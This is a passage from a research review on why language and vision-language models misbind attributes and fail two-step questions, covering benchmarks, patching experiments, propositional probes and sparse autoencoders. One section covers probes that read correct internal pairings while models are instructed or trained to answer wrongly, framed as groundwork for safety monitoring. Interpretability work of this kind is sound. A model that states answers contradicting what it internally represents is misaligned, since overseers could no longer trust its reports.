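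Models that gave each object's coordinates before its description did better than models that gave them afterward and models that wrote the same numbered list with dots in place of the coordinates. This suggests that numbering isn't the whole explanation. Giving the coordinates first may direct the model to one object before it has to name that object's features. After training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B also attended more to the target and less to the distractors. The researchers found similar benefits in Gemma 3 12B and LLaVA-1.5-7B.

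Pointing therefore seems to help, but the data don't fully support the claim that it "eliminates binding errors", because they mostly measure overall accuracy. Its advantage was also smaller on photographs. Both kinds of model had trouble counting people and objects in real scenes, even for numbers they had seen in training.

### Colours borrowed from a neighbour

Besides confusing objects of different kinds, such as squares and circles, a model can confuse objects of the same kind, for example by giving one car's colour as another's. *InstaBind-Lite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, August 2026) presents a benchmark for such errors. It contains 524 images, mostly photographs from the web and existing datasets, of three to six similar objects in a row. For a row of cars, its 9,580 questions would include the colour of the leftmost car, the position of the red car, the colour of the car to the right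 of the red one, and whether the middle car is red.

The benchmark counts a wrong answer as a misbinding if it matches the colour or place of another object in the group, and as a hallucination if it matches none of them. An ordinary accuracy score would count both as errors. In the table, "borrowed" and "invented" are percentages of all questions, and the last column is the percentage of borrowed answers that came from an adjacent object.

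| Model | Correct | Borrowed | Invented | From an adjacent object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.4 | 34.0 | 7.9 | 78.7 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 71.2 | 19.0 | 7.1 | 80.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 72.3 | 18.6 | 6.9 | 77.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.9 | 13.7 | 7.1 | 82.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.7 | 14.0 | 7.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.1 | 5.8 | 9.7 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 81.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 84.6 |

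The models differed mostly in how often they borrowed answers. LLaVA-1.5-7B borrowed answers almost six times as often as Gemini 3.5 Flash but invented them slightly less often. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the only model that invented more answers than it borrowed.

Xu and colleagues classify errors by their form, without examining the models' activations, and a borrowed answer can have causes other than misbinding. A model that mistakes dark blue for black will seem to have borrowed a colour if another car in the row is black. When a model is asked where the red car is, almost any wrong position belongs to another car, so a wrong random guess would almost always count as a misbinding.

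The large share of errors that name an adjacent object is also less striking because most of the groups are small. If a model picked one of the other objects at random in a row of n, it would pick an adjacent one with an average probability of 2/n. That is two thirds for a row of three, the size of about three quarters of the groups. Over the whole benchmark, random choices would be adjacent about 60% of the time, compared with 77–85% in the results. Some questions make adjacent errors even easier because they mention the adjacent object's colour. A model that answers "red" when asked for the colour of the car to the right of the red car may just be repeating a word from the question.

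The remaining difference is consistent with the model storing only an approximate position for each object, like the language models that retrieve a nearby entry from a long list. To test this explanation, researchers could repair the position IDs in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as Assouel and colleagues did, and check whether it gives objects their neighbours' colours less often. Xu and colleagues tried simpler remedies, such as cropping the picture around the object or asking the model to list the objects and their colours first. These helped some models but not others.

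The benchmark is also the most recent evidence that commercial models still make such errors. The evidence about mechanisms comes from older open models, mainly Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA and Gemma 3, because researchers need access to a model's activations to find its position IDs. Savietto and colleagues repeated the 2024 search experiment on three open models and found the same weakness. None of these studies repeated the feature-triplet test on the commercial models that have replaced GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5.

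## Two-step questions when the model knows both facts

A model can also fail when a question involves only one object, with no others to confuse it with. A language model may name the wrong person when asked to complete "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", even though it correctly completes "The performer of *Imagine* is" with John Lennon and "The spouse of John Lennon is" with Yoko Ono. John Lennon is the *bridge entity*, the answer to the first lookup and the subject of the second. His name does not appear in the question.

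The model learned both facts correctly in training but fails to use the first to look up the second, so this isn't a misbinding. The first lookup has to finish early enough that later layers can still do the second, and its result has to be in a form those layers can use.

### The compositionality gap

A wrong answer to a two-step question is a failure of composition only if the model knows both facts. In 2022, Press and colleagues tested this in GPT-3 models by asking the two single questions as well as the combined one. They called the share of failures among questions with both single answers right the *compositionality gap*:

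gap = 1 − (all three answers right) / (both single answers right).

If a model answers both single questions correctly in 200 cases, and also answers the combined question correctly in 120 of those, the gap is 40% (80 of 200). Press and colleagues found that the gap was no smaller in larger models, because they improved faster on single questions than on combined ones.

In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) measured the gap in newer models on four tasks, including naming the capital of the country that contains a given park. The gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest, but it did not shrink between the 70-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions.

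The gap can look smaller than it is if a model has a shortcut that skips the bridge. Many texts mention *Imagine* and Yoko Ono together, so a model could link the two without identifying the performer. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model that has often seen her name near "United States" may answer correctly without knowing the year. The researchers therefore excluded questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training.

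### Evidence for each lookup

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for the two lookups separately in LLaMA-2 models. One of their prompts was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", with Stevie Wonder as the bridge. They converted the hidden state at the end of the song's title into scores for possible next words, and compared the score for "Stevie" with the score it got when the prompt named a different song. At the best layer, the right song gave the higher score in 71% of cases in the smallest model and 78% in the largest, against 50% by chance.

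To test the second lookup, the researchers changed the hidden state slightly to raise the score for the bridge, then checked whether the model's answer moved closer to its answer for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did in 64% of cases in the smallest model and 61% in the largest. Larger models were therefore better at identifying the singer, but not at using his identity to find his mother. These effects are modest and show only which way the answer moved. A model could pass both tests and still get its answer mainly from a shortcut.

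### Finding the bridge too late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied when each lookup happens in six models, using questions like the one about *Imagine*. They dropped a question if the model gave the right answer to either of two shortened versions. A model that answers "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is" might just be naming a famous spouse, and one that gives the same answer to "The spouse of *Imagine* is" might be relying on her association with the song. These filters can still miss an answer that the model memorized for the complete question.

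The researchers looked for the bridge with *Patchscopes*, a method that has the model describe one of its own hidden states in words. They used a second prompt that gives a few examples of names followed by descriptions ("Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East") and ends with a placeholder, "x". They then replaced the hidden state at "x" with the one from "Imagine" and had the model continue the text. If it wrote about John Lennon, they counted the bridge as present in the "Imagine" state.

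The bridge, John Lennon, appeared at "Imagine" in 41–78% of cases, usually in the early layers. The final answer appeared at the last word of the question, usually in later layers. Blocking attention from the last word to "Imagine" often changed the answer, mostly when the block was in the middle layers. This suggests that early layers identify John Lennon, middle layers carry the information to the end of the question, and later layers look up his spouse.

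The sequence could fail because each layer has its own weights, and the model passes through the layers only once. Suppose a model stores the fact about Lennon's spouse in layers 8 to 12. If it identifies Lennon by layer 6, it can still look up his spouse. If it identifies him at layer 15, the layers that store the fact have already run, so the model can use the fact only if a later layer also stores it.

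Biran and colleagues tested this with *back-patching*. They ran a question once, saved the hidden state at one word from a later layer, and put it into an earlier layer at the same word in a second run. If a state from layer 15 goes into layer 6, the model can use the layers in between again, this time with the bridge already identified. The researchers don't have to supply the bridge themselves.

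The table shows when, on average, the bridge first became readable and how many wrong answers back-patching could correct. All the wrong answers are to questions where the model knew both single facts.

| Model | Layers in model | First layer with bridge, right answers | First layer with bridge, wrong answers | Errors corrected, patching at the song | Errors corrected, patching at the last word |
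|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

### What the 66% means

The percentages for corrected errors are upper limits, because Biran and colleagues tried every combination of a later layer and an earlier one and counted an error as corrected if any of them produced the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 such combinations. If each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the right answer by accident, at least one would succeed for 39% of the questions. Real patches are not independent, so accidents would be rarer. A fair comparison would count how many errors the same number of random disturbances corrects, but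 the main experiment doesn't include one.

Anyone using back-patching would also have to choose the layers before knowing the answer. A fixed choice would correct fewer errors and might spoil some right answers. The researchers report that right answers stayed right 100% of the time, but they again counted a success if any one combination of layers worked. They say back-patching isn't yet a practical method.

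The location of the successful patches is better evidence than their number. In LLaMA 2 13B, patches at the last word worked best when they moved a state from a high layer to a low one, and patches at the song never worked when they put the state into a high layer. Both results would be expected if the model needed more layers to finish.

The evidence that the bridge itself arrives late is weaker. For wrong answers, it appeared clearly later in LLaMA 3, at almost the same point in LLaMA 2 7B, and slightly earlier in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B. Patchscopes also recovered the right final answer from the last word in 33–65% of the cases that the model got wrong. In some of these, the model may have completed both lookups and then failed to output the result, as in the legible failures of binding. Or the second lookup may have happened during the Patchscopes decoding, since the copied state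 passes through more layers before the model writes anything.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) tests timing more directly. The researchers inserted a representation of the correct bridge at the end of its description in the question and varied the layer. This worked in layers 2 to 10 of Qwen2.5-7B and layers 6 to 12 of Qwen3-8B. Accuracy on the second lookup rose from 3–6% to 20–26%, most of the way to the 22–34% the models reached when the question named the bridge. Inserting the representation in late layers failed. So a bridge can arrive too late, although this test doesn't show how often this happens with ordinary questions.

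### Answers without a visible bridge

Some correct answers don't seem to involve the bridge. When Khandelwal and Pavlick asked Llama 3 (3B) for the birth year of a film's director, they found no trace of the director's name in the hidden states before the right year appeared. When they asked for the Spanish translation of a word's opposite, the English opposite appeared clearly before the Spanish word. Across tasks, the strength of the bridge's trace was only weakly related to accuracy.

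They found a better predictor of whether the bridge appears. For some tasks, adding one fixed vector to the input's representation gives roughly the answer's representation. The better this worked, the less sign of the bridge they found. The model may have learned such tasks as a single step. The bridge could also be present in a form their methods can't read, but a second decoding method and an intervention on the hidden states supported the same conclusion.

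In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) challenge the step-by-step account more broadly. They used Patchscopes on questions with up to four lookups. In Llama 3 8B, the final answer to four-step questions became readable at the last word at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge became readable at the subject of the question, at layer 5.6. They propose that early layers recall many related facts at once and that later attention layers pick out the answer.

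The reversal didn't occur on two-step questions, where the first bridge appeared at layer 4.6 and the answer at layer 10.1. Liu and colleagues also selected questions only by whether the model answered the combined and single questions correctly, which doesn't exclude lucky guesses or memorized associations. A shortcut would make the answer readable before any bridge. Their results are therefore a good reason not to assume that the model took the steps in order every time it answered correctly, but they don't contradict most of the account of two-step questions.

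### New facts about fictional people

A reliable way to rule out memorized answers is to teach a model invented facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) made up 693 two-fact chains, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 30 wordings of each question and answer. For 450 of the chains, the training also included the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", to teach the models to combine facts. They then tested the models on the combined questions for the other 243 chains.

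The models learned the single facts almost perfectly, but they did no better than chance on new questions that combined two of them. In the two models where the researchers could measure it, the right city was no more probable than a random city from another question. When the models wrote out the steps ("The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing"), they did well on the same questions.

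Timing alone can't explain such a complete failure. If training had put each fact into a random layer, the two facts in a chain would have been in the right order about half the time, so accuracy should have been around 50%. Balesni and colleagues forced the right order in Llama 3 8B by training only the first 12 layers on the first facts and only the next 12 on the second. Accuracy stayed near chance, although this training also weakened the model's knowledge of the individual facts.

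They then rewarded the model for representing the bridge in layer 10. It learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones, so the experiment can't show whether a model that had identified the bridge would have used it.

Accuracy did rise above zero when both facts of a chain were always in the same training document. But Russ and Showing then appear together, and the researchers point out that the model can learn to predict one directly from the other. This is the same shortcut as linking *Imagine* to Yoko Ono. Accuracy also rose above zero without any training when the prompt contained both facts, mixed with those from ten other chains. Attention can then find both facts in the text, so the model doesn't have to retrieve either from its weights.

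The best evidence of real composition came from questions that joined a new fact to an old one. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. The model had learned who created Scala in its original training, but no text connected the creator with the fictional person. Over 17 sets of such facts, the model answered about 20% of the combined questions correctly. It knew over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones, so it would have answered roughly 64% correctly if it had always combined the facts it knew. By this estimate, it combined them in fewer than a third of the cases where it could have.

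A few of these questions might still allow a shortcut. For example, the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen was born in Finland, which a model might guess from her Finnish surname. Surnames don't help with the questions about programming languages.

### The right entity in the wrong form

Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model needs one representation of the bridge entity to output its name and another to look up facts about it. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce a hidden state that makes "Hay" the next word. When it learns where Hay was born, it starts from the word "Hay" in the input. This training doesn't require the state that outputs "Hay" to resemble the state that the second lookup uses.

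Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, using an 8-layer transformer trained from scratch on 40,000 made-up facts. The training included every fact on its own, but only 95% of the facts also appeared in combined questions. The table shows how the model did on new combinations. "Practised" facts had appeared in combined questions during training, and "isolated" facts had not.

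| First fact | Second fact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Succeeds |
| Isolated | Practised | Succeeds after longer training |
| Practised | Isolated | Fails |
| Isolated | Isolated | Fails |

Only the second fact mattered. The first lookup was evidently working, since the model identified the bridge by layer 5, and Zhang and colleagues could replace the bridge's hidden state with one from a different fact about the same entity without changing the answer. Their explanation is that when a fact appears on its own, the lower layers do the lookup and the upper layers only convert the result into an output. The upper layers therefore never learn to do the lookup themselves, which a two-step question requires.

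This could also explain a result that puzzled Balesni and colleagues. Their model succeeded when the first fact was new and the second was old, but failed when both were new. The model may well have used an old fact, such as who created Scala, as a second step during its original training, but it had not used a new fact about Hay that way. Balesni and colleagues concluded that one old fact is enough, but they tested only new facts followed by old ones. Reversing the order would test this explanation, and Zhang and colleagues' results predict that the model would fail.

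Zhang and colleagues then made the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four, so that the input passes through the same layers twice. Any fact available to the first lookup is then available to the second. Accuracy rose to 97% when only the second fact was isolated and 84% when both were. In a Llama-style model trained on sentences about real entities, the figures were 74% and 62%. The cosine similarity between the bridge's hidden state and the state the model computes when it reads the entity's name also rose, from about zero to 0.81. Sharing weights therefore fixes both the timing and the form, so these results don't show which matters more.

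A different remedy changes only the training data. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) adds examples in which the model reads an entity's name and must output the same name. This teaches the model to connect the entity as an input with the entity as an output, and it enabled small models to answer two-step questions they had failed.

Larger models show signs of the same mismatch. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* examined models that researchers had fine-tuned to replace an old fact with a new one, such as a person's country of citizenship. The models could state the new country, but the second lookup often still used the old one. In 25–56% of the errors, the models gave the correct bridge as their final answer, such as "Japan" when asked for a head of state.

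### Writing the bridge down

Writing out the steps solves both problems. Once a model has written "John Lennon", the name is part of its input, in the same form as any other name, and the model can use all its layers for the second lookup. Restating a pairing near the question can similarly help with binding.

Khandelwal and Pavlick report that models that reason in writing before they answer have smaller compositionality gaps. The gap was 18% for o4-mini, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, and 31% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI hasn't published how its two models differ, so it's hard to know how much of the difference between them comes from the written reasoning. The remaining gaps don't show that models fail to use a bridge they have written down, because the researchers counted only exact matches as correct and didn't separate errors in the reasoning from errors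 in the final answer.

### Two-step answers in 2026

Recent models do much better without writing out their reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, published in January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt asked models questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" and required an immediate answer. Few texts would mention Tesla and that element together, and Greenblatt designed the questions so that always guessing the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

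| Model | Two lookups | Three lookups |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance with four lookups. The table doesn't give compositionality gaps, because some errors may come from single facts the model didn't know. Gemini's scores are also less certain than the others. Its reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt started its answer for it and marked any response with reasoning as wrong. He notes a small chance that Gemini sometimes produced hidden reasoning anyway.

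In a second comparison, models did much worse when one lookup depended on others. Claude Opus 4.5 could add two facts, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, with 85.7% accuracy. When it had to name the element whose atomic number equalled the sum of two such facts, accuracy fell to 7.3%. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 89% and 36%. A model can look up both facts at the same time, but it can't look up the element until it has their sum. When the prompt included tables of all the relevant facts, and the problem and tables were repeated, Opus 4.5 answered two-step and three-step questions perfectly. This supports Balesni and colleagues' finding that models can combine facts in the prompt more easily than facts in their weights.

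For the Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 results in the table, Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question. This filler raised Gemini's accuracy on two-step questions from 46% to 60% and Opus 4's from 17% to 31%. The gains are surprising if the only problem is a shortage of layers, because extra tokens don't make a model deeper. At each layer, a token can use only what earlier tokens had computed by the layer before. But the extra tokens do give the model many more places to attempt the lookups in parallel, and perhaps one of them has the bridge in time for the second lookup. Greenblatt measured only the answers, so testing this explanation would require tracing the bridge through the filler in a model whose hidden states researchers can access.

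## Whether interpretability tools recover the pairing

Researchers can find out whether a model has identified the bridge in a two-step question by detecting a single feature, such as the one for John Lennon. Detecting a pairing is harder, because a tool also has to work out which features belong together. "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." and "Greg is a physicist. Laura is a nurse." contain the same names and jobs, so a list of features isn't enough to distinguish them.

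### Turning hidden states into statements

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built a tool that recovers the pairing. Given the first text about Greg and Laura, it should produce the statements WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist).

The tool first identifies individual words, using separate linear probes for names, countries, foods and jobs. At every token, each probe compares the hidden state with a vector for each word on its list. It outputs the word whose vector matches best, or "none" if no match passes a threshold. The vector for a job, for example, is the average hidden state for that job minus the average over all jobs.

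The tool then compares each country, food or job with every name in the text and pairs it with the name that has the highest *binding similarity*. It doesn't have to detect the relation separately, because a country is always where someone lives and a job is always what they do.

This procedure attaches every attribute it detects to exactly one name. If a text says that Greg and Laura are both nurses and uses the word only once, the procedure will attach the job to only one of them. If the text says that Greg is not a nurse, the procedure will still attach the job to a name. It also reads at most one job from each hidden state, unlike Bogdan and Lindsey's multi-slot probes, which can read the traits of two characters from one full stop.

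### Finding the binding subspace

Binding similarity depends on the binding subspace, which contains the markers that link names to attributes. Feng and colleagues found this subspace by erasing pairings and looking for small changes that restored them.

They used texts such as "John lives in Spain. Mary lives in Singapore." They moved the two names' markers to their midpoint, and the two countries' markers to theirs, so that each name matched both countries equally well. They could then add a small vector x on the name side and a small vector y on the country side. F(x, y) is the probability that the model gives the right country, averaged over both people and 20 texts.

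Adding x alone shouldn't help, because the two countries still have the same marker, and adding y alone shouldn't help either. Only a matching x and y can restore the pairing. For small vectors, this means that

F(x, y) ≈ F(0, 0) + xᵀHy.

H is part of the Hessian of F, the matrix of F's second derivatives. Each entry measures how much a change along one name dimension alters the effect on F of a change along one country dimension.

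The model, Tulu-2-13B, has hidden states with 5,120 dimensions. The researchers used a singular value decomposition, H = USVᵀ, to rank directions by their effect on the pairing, and kept the top 50. U contains the directions for names, V contains those for countries, and S contains their strengths. The binding similarity of two hidden states h₁ and h₂ is

d(h₁, h₂) = h₁ᵀ U S² Uᵀ h₂.

Suppose there are only two directions, both with strength 1. If "Greg" and "nurse" both have coordinates (1, −1) and "physicist" has coordinates (−1, 1), then "Greg" has a similarity of 2 with "nurse" and −2 with "physicist".

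The formula uses U for both names and attributes, and takes both hidden states from layer 15 of 40. Feng and colleagues think a name and its attribute have the same marker at that layer, but the attribute's marker has changed by the time the model reads it, around layer 30. A tool that compared markers at the wrong layer might therefore miss the match.

The researchers tested whether the model uses this subspace by swapping the 50-dimensional parts of two names' hidden states in texts about three people. The model then gave each person the other's country. The swap also worked when it involved the third person, although the researchers had found the subspace from texts about two people. Random subspaces could not switch the pairing without also switching the names.

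With three people, the similarity score didn't clearly separate the second person from the third, perhaps because some of the 50 directions have nothing to do with binding. Feng and colleagues write that their method may be too noisy for texts about more than two people.

### Accuracy on stories and translations

Each text in the main tests made six statements, giving the country, favourite food and job of two people. The researchers wrote the texts from a fixed template, then had GPT-3.5-turbo rewrite them as short stories and translate the stories into Spanish. They trained the probes only on the template texts but used some stories and translations to set the thresholds.

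For comparison, they asked the model itself about each person. The table gives the percentage of texts with all six statements right, followed by the *Jaccard index*, the number of statements in both the output and the correct set divided by the number in either. If a tool gets one of the six pairings wrong, five statements are in both sets and seven are in either, so the index is 5/7, or 0.71. The last four rows are from tests that made the model answer wrongly.

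| Text | Model's answers | Propositional probes |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 100% (1.00) | 97% (0.99) |
| Story | 93% (0.98) | 55% (0.90) |
| Spanish story | 40% (0.78) | 26% (0.78) |
| Template, with an instruction to answer wrongly | 7% (0.49) | 98% (0.99) |
| Story, with the same instruction | 4% (0.48) | 55% (0.90) |
| Spanish story, with the same instruction | 6% (0.51) | 24% (0.76) |
| Spanish story, after training to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0% (0.00) | 9% (0.68) |

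Many of the tool's errors on stories came from misidentifying features rather than pairing them wrongly. The name probe found exactly the right names in 99% of stories, and the probes for countries, jobs and foods were right in 92%, 88% and 85%. If these errors were independent, all four probes would be right in about 68% of stories. The tool got everything right in 55%, so it would have paired everything correctly in about four fifths of the stories where it had the right features.

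The probes recovered the pairings less accurately when the word order was unusual. In one test, the text introduced Alice and Bob as friends, then gave the country of "the latter" before that of "the former". The probes got both countries right in 44% of these texts. Assigning each country to a random person would give 25%, and pairing the first name with the first country would give 0%. In most failures, the probes assigned both countries to the same person. Accuracy rose to 76% when the researchers required a different person for each country. The subspace therefore seems to contain information about order as well as meaning, which fits the evidence that binding markers track the order of entities.

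### When the model's answers contradict the text

Instructing the model to answer wrongly changed its answers a lot but barely affected the probes. Training it to answer wrongly in Spanish did affect them, and the share of Spanish stories for which the probes got all six statements right fell from 26% to 9%. The probes still recovered most of the pairings, even though the model's own answers were always wrong.

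These results show that a model can represent a text correctly and then contradict it. They are less informative about ordinary mistakes. A model instructed to give wrong answers may need to work out the right one first, and training a model to answer wrongly could change how it answers without changing how it represents the text. In the experiments on legible failures, which used unedited models and ordinary questions, the probes were right on only about a third of the errors.

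A third test used gender stereotypes, a more ordinary source of error. The model read a text that gave the countries where a nurse and a CEO lived, then the gender of the person living in each country. When the CEO was female and the nurse was male, the model often answered with the stereotypical genders. The probes were biased too, but much less. Feng and colleagues conclude that stereotypes affect both how the model forms the pairings and how it uses them to answer. A monitor that reads the pairings can correct only for the second effect.

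No one seems to have published an independent replication of the full method. The closest result is from Dai and colleagues (2026), who ran the gender test on the same model with a probe based on their grid of persons and relations.

| Text | Model's answers | Propositional probes' binding similarity | Grid-based probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the stereotype | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| Contradicts the stereotype | 56% | 83% | 94% |

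Dai and colleagues estimated the first two columns from the original paper's bar charts instead of rerunning the older method. They also fitted their probe to texts with the same structure as the test but different people and places, while the older subspace came from simple sentences about names and countries. The results confirm that the pairing is often readable when the model answers wrongly, but they aren't a fair comparison of the two methods.

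Neither method has been tested much on real documents. Dai and colleagues tried theirs on a standard collection of documents with labelled relations. The method recovered the markers better from documents that resembled its training examples than from others.

### Splitting a hidden state into features

Propositional probes need researchers to decide in advance which names, countries, foods and jobs to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* finds its own features and rewrites each hidden state as a few active ones from a large dictionary. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) gives the usual formula:

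z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz

Here x is the hidden state at one token, and z lists how active each feature is. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which switches most features off. Each column of D is one feature's direction, so x̂ is a weighted sum of the active features' directions. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping the number of active features small. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

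*Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, tested whether such features include pairings. The researchers trained a transformer with two attention layers to answer questions about a list of facts, which it did perfectly. The model was small enough for them to work out how it did this.

Take the fact "Alice lives in Paris". The first layer stores two things at the fact's place in the list. One is an *address*, which combines the entity, Alice, with the relation, "lives in". The other is a *payload*, Paris. The address is close to a simple sum:

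address ≈ u(Alice) + v(lives in).

When the question is where Alice lives, the second layer compares the same combination with every address and retrieves the payload of the best match. If all the u and v vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the correct fact scores 2. "Alice works in Rome" and "Bob lives in London" each score 1, because only half of each address matches.

The blog post *relational composition*, which seems to describe the same model, shows how separate the address and the payload are. Probing one attention head in the first layer recovered the address perfectly but the payload with 0% accuracy. Probing the other head recovered the payload with 100% accuracy.

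### What the autoencoders missed

*Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* reports that linear probes recovered the combined address with 100% accuracy, and that sums of entity and relation vectors explained 99.8% of its variance. In activation patching experiments, changing the address switched the model's prediction to a wrong alternative, which is evidence that the model uses the address.

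Sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations didn't have clean individual features for the combined addresses. Yet their reconstructions, x̂, still contained enough information for the model to do the task perfectly. The autoencoders had therefore preserved the pairing, though nobody could read it by finding one feature per address.

This is less surprising if the address is a sum. An autoencoder could then represent it fully with one feature for Alice and another for "lives in". Someone who knew that each place in the list holds only one fact could recover the address from the features active together there. With 50 people and 10 relations, this takes 60 features, while a separate feature for every combination takes 500.

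But the usual training penalty can favour combinations. Many autoencoders are trained with a penalty proportional to the total activity of their features. Two perpendicular features with an activity of 1 each have a total activity of 2, while a single feature pointing along their sum needs an activity of only √2, about 1.41. Whether an autoencoder learns parts or combinations may therefore depend on the size of its dictionary and the strength of the penalty. The result from one small model doesn't show that larger dictionaries for larger models would also lack combined features.

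### Why "Greg" and "nurse" are not enough

Safety researchers hope to use features to monitor what a model represents. But if the features for "Greg" and "nurse" are both active somewhere in a text, that doesn't show that Greg is the nurse. Knowing which tokens activated the features helps, but the name nearest to "nurse" isn't always the right one, as in "Greg, unlike Laura, is a nurse."

Control experiments with propositional probes show how much is lost when a tool has the right features but not their pairing. On the template texts, the probes for individual words were right at least 99% of the time. Feng and colleagues kept these probes but replaced the binding subspace with a random one of the same size, and the tool never got all six statements right. Its Jaccard index was 0.33, the same as if it had assigned everything to one person. That would get three of the six statements right,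 out of nine distinct statements in the predicted and true sets combined.

A subspace that works for interventions may still not work for reading. Another method, which searches directly for a subspace where swaps change the model's answer, found one that could swap the first two people. But when used to measure similarity, that subspace gave a Jaccard index of 0.35.

Some researchers now test for presence and pairing separately. Tang and colleagues used one set of probes to detect which objects a text mentioned and another to detect which box each object was in. In one of their examples, the text mentions a jar that isn't in any box at the end. A probe for "jar" should give a positive result, and a probe for its location should place it in none of the boxes.

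### Could a dictionary include pairings?

The design of a sparse autoencoder allows a feature for "Greg is a nurse" or for a binding marker such as "belongs to the second person". A feature for each complete statement would make monitoring easy, but the dictionary would need a separate feature for every combination.

Markers are more efficient because the same few can be reused for any names and attributes, but they are harder to recognize. A marker for the second person mentioned might be active at "Laura" and "physicist" in one text and at "Bob" and "Thailand" in another, and these words have no meaning in common. Wattenberg and Viégas warn that researchers who look for meaningful vectors may therefore miss relational information, which they call "dark matter". A monitor that found the markers would still have to match the one on each name with the one on each attribute.

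Some evidence from small models suggests that researchers should look at how active a feature is, not just whether it is active. *Order by Scale* found that a small transformer represented the order of its inputs through the relative sizes of vectors in a weighted sum. For example, 2a + b could mean that a comes first, and a + 2b that b does. Both sums have the same two active features, so recording only which features are active doesn't distinguish them. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* trained autoencoders on a model of this kind and found features whose activation values corresponded to different orders. So an autoencoder can capture some relational information, at least in a toy model, if researchers keep the activation values.

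Researchers can also build chosen features into the dictionary. *AlignSAE* (2025) reserved one feature for each type of relation in an autoencoder for GPT-2 and trained those features on labelled examples. The paper calls this "binding", but the method ties a relation to a feature, not an attribute to an entity. A feature for "lives in" would be the same whether Alice or Bob lived in Paris. The same approach might work for binding markers, since researchers can label which person each attribute belongs to. To show that the resulting features carried the pairing, they would have to swap them between two people and check that the model's answers swapped too.
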